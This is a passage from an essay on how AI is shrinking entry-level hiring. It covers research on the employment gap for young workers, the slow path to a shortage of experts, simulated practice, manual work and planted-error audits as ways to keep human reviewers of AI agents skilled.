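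Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had been 15% a year earlier, and it grew mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more left or lost their jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add that employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. Firms therefore seem to want more of the experienced workers that entry-level jobs used to produce.

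It isn't clear how much of this AI caused. The gap shrinks after an adjustment for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

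Unemployment figures look less alarming, though the Stanford institute SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Jane Wu also co-wrote the paper that predicts the missing junior loop.

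Both findings could be right, because graduates who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may take one in another occupation. On Stanford's *Canaries Dashboard*, for example, employment has grown more among the youngest home health aides than among older ones. A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of an accountant has a job, but won't be checking supplier lists in ten years.

Students seem to be responding to the job market too. Enrolment in American computing programmes has fallen. Part of the fall may be a correction, since computing was until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects. Some press reports blame AI, but they can't show how much enrolment would have fallen anyway.

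A fall in recruitment takes a long time to cause a shortage of experts. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members who each work for 40 years, so it recruits 2,500 people a year. If recruitment drops by 19% and stays there, the profession will be only 5% smaller after ten years, and the number of people with at least ten years' experience won't have changed. That number only starts to fall after that, and training replacements then takes another ten years. A firm that doesn't act until it can't find senior staff will be too late, unless machines can do the judging by then.

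### How much skill is enough, and how to practise it

Checking automated work may not require expert skill. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, intermediate users succeeded almost as often as experts, so a profession that produced fewer experts might still have plenty of adequate judges. But people need practice even to reach an intermediate level, and expert skill may matter more for catching subtle errors.

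Simulated practice could replace some of the lost work. Cline (2026) describes how junior lawyers learn by drafting a memorandum and revising it after a senior lawyer corrects it. This fits *deliberate practice*, in which people repeatedly attempt tasks slightly beyond their ability and get immediate feedback. A firm could give trainees old cases with known answers. This would be easy in accounting, because old ledgers are still on file and a trainee's mistakes would do no harm.

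There is little evidence yet on how well such practice works. KPMG has a tax simulation for trainees, and six firms are trying out a tool for practising depositions, but The Signal notes that all the published figures concern satisfaction. In a small trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), therapy students rated practice 1.3 points more useful on a seven-point scale when AI commented on it and they reflected on particular things they had said. These ratings don't show whether the students became better therapists.

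Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that no simulator could prepare operators for unforeseen faults. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

### Working without AI and planting errors

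Another remedy is to keep doing some of the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant themselves for a short period in each shift. Operators at one plant she knew of evidently wanted to do this, since they switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that constant use of autopilots could weaken their skills.

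For the accountant's firm, this could double as an independent audit of the agent. Each week, a junior could reconcile a few randomly chosen suppliers' accounts by hand before seeing the agent's figures. The accountant could help work out which figures were right wherever they differed, so the junior would get practice with feedback. This would take up some of the time the agent saves, but the firm has to do audits anyway.

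A firm can also plant errors to find out whether its reviewers still notice them. Airports have tested security screeners this way for many years. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and afterwards shows the screener which ones were fake. This measures how many threats screeners catch and gives them practice at spotting things they would otherwise almost never see.

If the accountant checks 24 lists a day and the firm plants one error a week, the firm will have about 50 results after a year. If the accountant caught 40 of them, the firm could estimate the catch rate at 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the accountant has stopped looking, but not to detect a small decline in the catch rate.

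Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. At an error rate of 0.85%, one planted error a week would roughly double the number of wrong lists the accountant sees. The firm can limit the loss of trust by revealing each planted error soon after the check, so that the accountant can still judge how often the agent itself is wrong. Before it pays anyone, the firm also has to remove any planted errors the accountant misses.

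Somebody has to think of an error before planting it, so a reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss an unfamiliar one. A firm could plant a wider range of errors by including ones that juniors found while doing the work by hand.
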